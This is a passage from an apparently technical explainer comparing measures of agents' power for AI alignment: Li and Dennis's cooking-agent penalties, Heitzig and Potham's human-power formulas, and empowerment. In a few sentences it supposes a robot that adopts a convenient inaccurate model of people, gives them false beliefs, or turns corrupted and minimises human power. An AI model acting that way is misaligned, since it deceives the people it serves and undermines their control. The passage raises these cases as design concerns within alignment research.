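| Training | Reward, ordinary | Power over each cook, ordinary | Reward, explosive | Power over each cook, explosive |
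|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward only** | 104.9 | 217 and 204 | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| **Injected sabotage** | 94.2 | 118 and 71 | 105.0 | 297,351 and 78,370 |
| **Penalty at every step** | 94.4 | 86 and 77 | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

In the ordinary kitchen, both methods cut the cooks' power over each other by roughly half or more and reduced their reward by about a tenth. In the explosive kitchen, only the penalty at every step worked. Injected sabotage happened about once in 10,000 steps, too rarely for the agents to learn much from it. The cooks trained with the penalty gave up about a tenth of their reward to protect themselves from a colleague who shared their goal and so had no reason to harm them.

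These experiments from 2023 are small, and Li and Dennis tested the methods only on agents with a common goal. Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, extended the measure to messages. They compare an agent's expected return after the message it received with its return after the most harmful message a colleague could have sent. They also consider messages that are harmless individually but harmful together. They report that the penalty reduced the damage from harmful messages in two test environments. They chose environments with several acceptable solutions, because the penalty can change what agents do only if they have a reasonable alternative, as the cooks did with their own pots.

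### A pessimistic planner and a realistic score

Heitzig and Potham combine the worst case and the expected case without averaging them. In their 2025 measure of human power, they assume that people plan for the worst action a robot hasn't ruled out, then score those plans against what the robot will actually do.

This pessimistic assumption applies only to the robot. In the model, the person has fixed expectations about other people, based partly on social norms. The model also allows for habits and mistakes.

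Suppose a person might want either of two errands done. She can do either one herself with a 30% chance of success, or ask a robot that would in fact carry out any request. If the robot hasn't committed to anything, the worst that could happen after a request is that nothing gets done, so she does the errand herself and her chance of success is 30%. If the robot commits to doing what she asks, she asks it, and her chance rises to 100%.

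The robot's objective is to increase human power, so it now has a reason to make the commitment. Heitzig and Potham want this incentive because their robot doesn't know what people want. A commitment leaves the person fewer harmful actions to plan around, which can't worsen her worst case, whatever her goal is. The robot therefore doesn't need to guess her goal. The incentive would also encourage it to label its buttons correctly and to promise to respond to commands in predictable ways.

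The errand example also shows that a commitment matters because the person is pessimistic. If she thought help and refusal equally likely, a commitment would change nothing, because she would ask the robot without one, since 50% is better than 30%.

### A given model of human behaviour

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham no longer require the person to expect the worst. The robot uses a model of how people with a given goal behave, which can include trust, suspicion, habits and mistakes. The modeled people can adapt to what they have seen the robot do, but they don't know its policy, so they don't play a best response to it.

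The robot still has an incentive to make commitments, but in a different form. Heitzig and Potham consider a perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might take any action it hasn't ruled out. They prove that if the robot fully maximises human power, it is optimal for it to commit at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway. The robot behaves as before, but the person now knows what it will do and can plan accordingly. The proof assumes that the person's goals don't depend on whether the robot makes a commitment.

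The commitment doesn't always increase the person's power, though. If she thinks help and refusal are equally likely and would succeed alone 30% of the time, she asks for help anyway and the promise adds nothing. If she would succeed alone 60% of the time, she doesn't ask without a promise, so a promise raises her chance of success from 60% to 100%. The strength of the incentive now depends on what people believe about the robot.

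This is more realistic than assuming that everyone expects the worst, but it makes the score depend on how accurate the behaviour model is. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model and overestimate how much power people have. They also acknowledge that the robot might give people false beliefs about others if those beliefs helped them reach their goals.

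Both papers suggest another way to include the worst case. The designer can tell the robot to assume a small chance at each step that it will break down, or that it will become corrupted and start to minimise human power. The robot would then have a reason to avoid making people dependent on it. As with Li and Dennis's adversary, somebody has to choose how often the hostile behaviour occurs.

### The exponent for reliability

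Both of Heitzig and Potham's measures turn the chances of reaching different goals into a single number. If *C*(*g*) is the person's chance of reaching goal *g*, her power in bits is

log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. The 2026 paper also discounts goals that take longer to reach, which the examples below leave out.

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1^ζ + 1^ζ = 2, or 1 bit, for any exponent ζ. If she instead chooses which of two coins to toss, and each coin leads to one of two outcomes of its own, there are four possible outcomes. She can reach any one of them with probability 1/2, so her score is 4 · (1/2)^ζ.

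| ζ | Two certain outcomes | Two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 (1 bit) | 2 (1 bit) |
| **2** | 2 (1 bit) | 1 (0 bits) |
| **3** | 2 (1 bit) | 1/2 (−1 bit) |

With an exponent of 1, the two positions are equal. Any higher exponent favours the certain outcomes.

Heitzig and Potham derived this formula in 2026 from several conditions on how power should behave. One is that power should rise when probability moves from a goal the person is less likely to reach to one she is more likely to reach. With ζ = 2, chances of 0.4 and 0.6 score 0.52, and moving 0.1 from the first to the second raises the score to 0.58. Another condition is that multiplying every chance by the same factor shouldn't change how positions rank. The logarithm comes from requiring that a person's total power across two unrelated situations equal the sum of her power in each.

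The condition about moving probability is open to dispute, because it means a robot can increase a person's power by making her easy goals easier at the expense of her hard ones.

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting the exponent ζ to 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who fully controls which of *k* outcomes occurs has log₂ *k* bits of power. If chance alone decides and every outcome is equally likely, her power is (1 − ζ) · log₂ *k* bits, which is −log₂ *k* when ζ is 2. The symmetry is neat, but it doesn't show that people should care about reliability to exactly that degree.

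#### Why reliability isn't a guarantee

Suppose one person can reach either of two goals with probability 0.9, while another can reach a single goal for certain. With the exponent ζ = 2, the first scores 2 · 0.81 = 1.62 and the second scores 1. The first person ranks higher despite being unable to guarantee either goal, unless ζ exceeds about 6.6.

As the exponent grows, goals with a chance below 1 count for less. In the limit, the score is the number of goals the person is certain to reach. But this certainty depends on what the robot and other people will actually do, not on what they could do. If an opponent could stop the person but never will, her chance of success is still 1, so the goal counts in full whatever the exponent.

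The exponent does affect the robot's choices. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of them. The robot could do one of the tasks immediately, commit to doing A if she presses one button and B if she presses the other, or leave the buttons unexplained and respond to them as it has privately planned. With ζ = 2 and a fully rational person, the 2025 measure gives the following scores:

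| The robot's choice | Chance of getting A if she wants it | Chance of getting B if she wants it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commits to what the buttons do** | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| **Does A immediately** | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| **Responds to unexplained buttons** | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 bit |

When the buttons are unexplained, the person expects the worst from both and picks one at random. Heitzig and Potham note that she would also pick at random if she thought the robot equally likely to do either task, so her pessimism makes no difference in this example. The low score comes from the exponent, which ranks an even chance at each of two results below one certain result that she had no part in choosing.

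#### When more options reduce power

In an option table, adding a row can't lower what the agent can guarantee or attain if nobody else reacts. Under Heitzig and Potham's measures, more options can reduce a person's power even then, because she may make mistakes. Suppose each option leads to a different goal, and she is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other particular option. With *k* options, she picks correctly with probability 10/(9 + *k*). If ζ is 2, her score is

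*k* · (10/(9 + *k*))².

Her power is highest with nine options, at about 1.5 bits, and falls to about −0.25 bits with 100. A robot that maximised this measure would therefore offer her nine options even if it could offer 100.

### The link to empowerment

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham compare their measure with empowerment, the most information that a person's actions could carry about what happens later. If a fully rational person makes one choice, every outcome is a separate goal, and ζ is 1, then her power in bits is at least as high as her empowerment.

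*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a limit in the other direction, that a person's power implies a minimum amount of empowerment. This limit also holds over many steps. The proof uses a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens.

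Suppose the person has one of *N* equally likely goals, and nothing that happens can satisfy two of them. If she usually gets what she wants, an observer can guess her goal by seeing which one she achieved. The guess will be right at least as often as she succeeds, on average. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, turns this success rate into a minimum amount of information about her goal. Her goal can affect the world only through her actions, so her actions must be able to carry at least that much information. This gives

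minimum implied by power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

With two goals, each of which the person reaches 90% of the time, the minimum is about 0.53 bits.

The reverse doesn't hold, since a person can have a lot of empowerment and no ability to reach her goals. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. One robot blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven unrelated switches. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits per step and 9 bits in total. Another robot freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she wants, which gives her only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore act like the first robot.

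Goal revelation can also be high when the person never succeeds. Suppose a control panel gives her what she wants 90% of the time, and then somebody rewires it so that two buttons trade functions. If she keeps pressing the same buttons, she never reaches her goal, but an observer who knows about the swap can work out what it is as well as before.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random situations where a person takes one of eight actions and gets one of five outcomes. With ζ at 1, her power averaged 1.23 bits, her empowerment 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 bits, and the minimum implied by her power 0.27 bits. The measures tended to rise and fall together, but the situation that scored highest often depended on the measure. When situations were compared in groups of 50, the same one scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of groups, and on both goal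 revelation and the minimum implied by power in 41.8%. These simulations favour agreement between the measures, because every outcome is a possible goal and there are no irrelevant switches.

### Interference that is possible but unused

The table compares the measures on one example. An agent must try one of two doors, which lead to different rooms, and a guard can lock both, so the agent stays outside only if the guard locks them. The possible goals are to be in the first room, in the second room or outside, and a goal scores 1 if the agent reaches it. The first two rows are for an agent that wants to be in a particular room. The other rows cover all three goals, with ζ = 2 for Heitzig and Potham's measures.

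| Measure | Assumption about the guard | No guard | Guard never uses the key | Guard always uses the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixture of worst and expected score** | Hostile with weight *w* | 1 | 1 − *w* | 0 |
| **Li and Dennis's penalised return** | Could turn hostile for one step | 1 | 1 − λ | 0 |
| **Heitzig and Potham, 2025** | Agent plans for the worst, guard acts as expected | 1 bit | −1 bit | 0 bits |
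| **Heitzig and Potham, 2026** | Guard acts as expected, agent expects to get in | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| **Empowerment** | Guard acts as expected | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the column for a guard who never uses the key, the agent is in the same kind of position as the kindly master's slave. The mixture and the penalised return both lower the agent's score because of the unused key, by an amount that depends entirely on the weight. Both still rank this agent above one that the guard always keeps out, which a security value can't do.

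The 2025 measure ranks those two agents the other way round. An agent that plans for the worst expects the guard to keep it out of whichever room it chooses, so it picks a room at random and ends up in the right one only half the time. If the guard always uses the key, the agent is certain to be outside, and the exponent gives that certainty a higher score. This is a poor result for a measure of power, because an agent that wanted a particular room would surely try that door, even if it expected the guard to keep it out.

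The unused key affects the 2026 measure only if it changes what the agent does. If the agent is so sure of being kept out that it picks a door at random, its power falls to −1 bit, even though the guard would have let it into either room. Empowerment doesn't reflect this loss, because it depends on the most influence the agent's actions could have, not on how the agent behaves.

If the guard throws the key away and the agent knows it, the scores under the mixture, the penalised return and the 2025 measure all rise to what they would be with no guard. The 2026 measure rises only if the agent had been picking a door at random, and empowerment stays at 1 bit.
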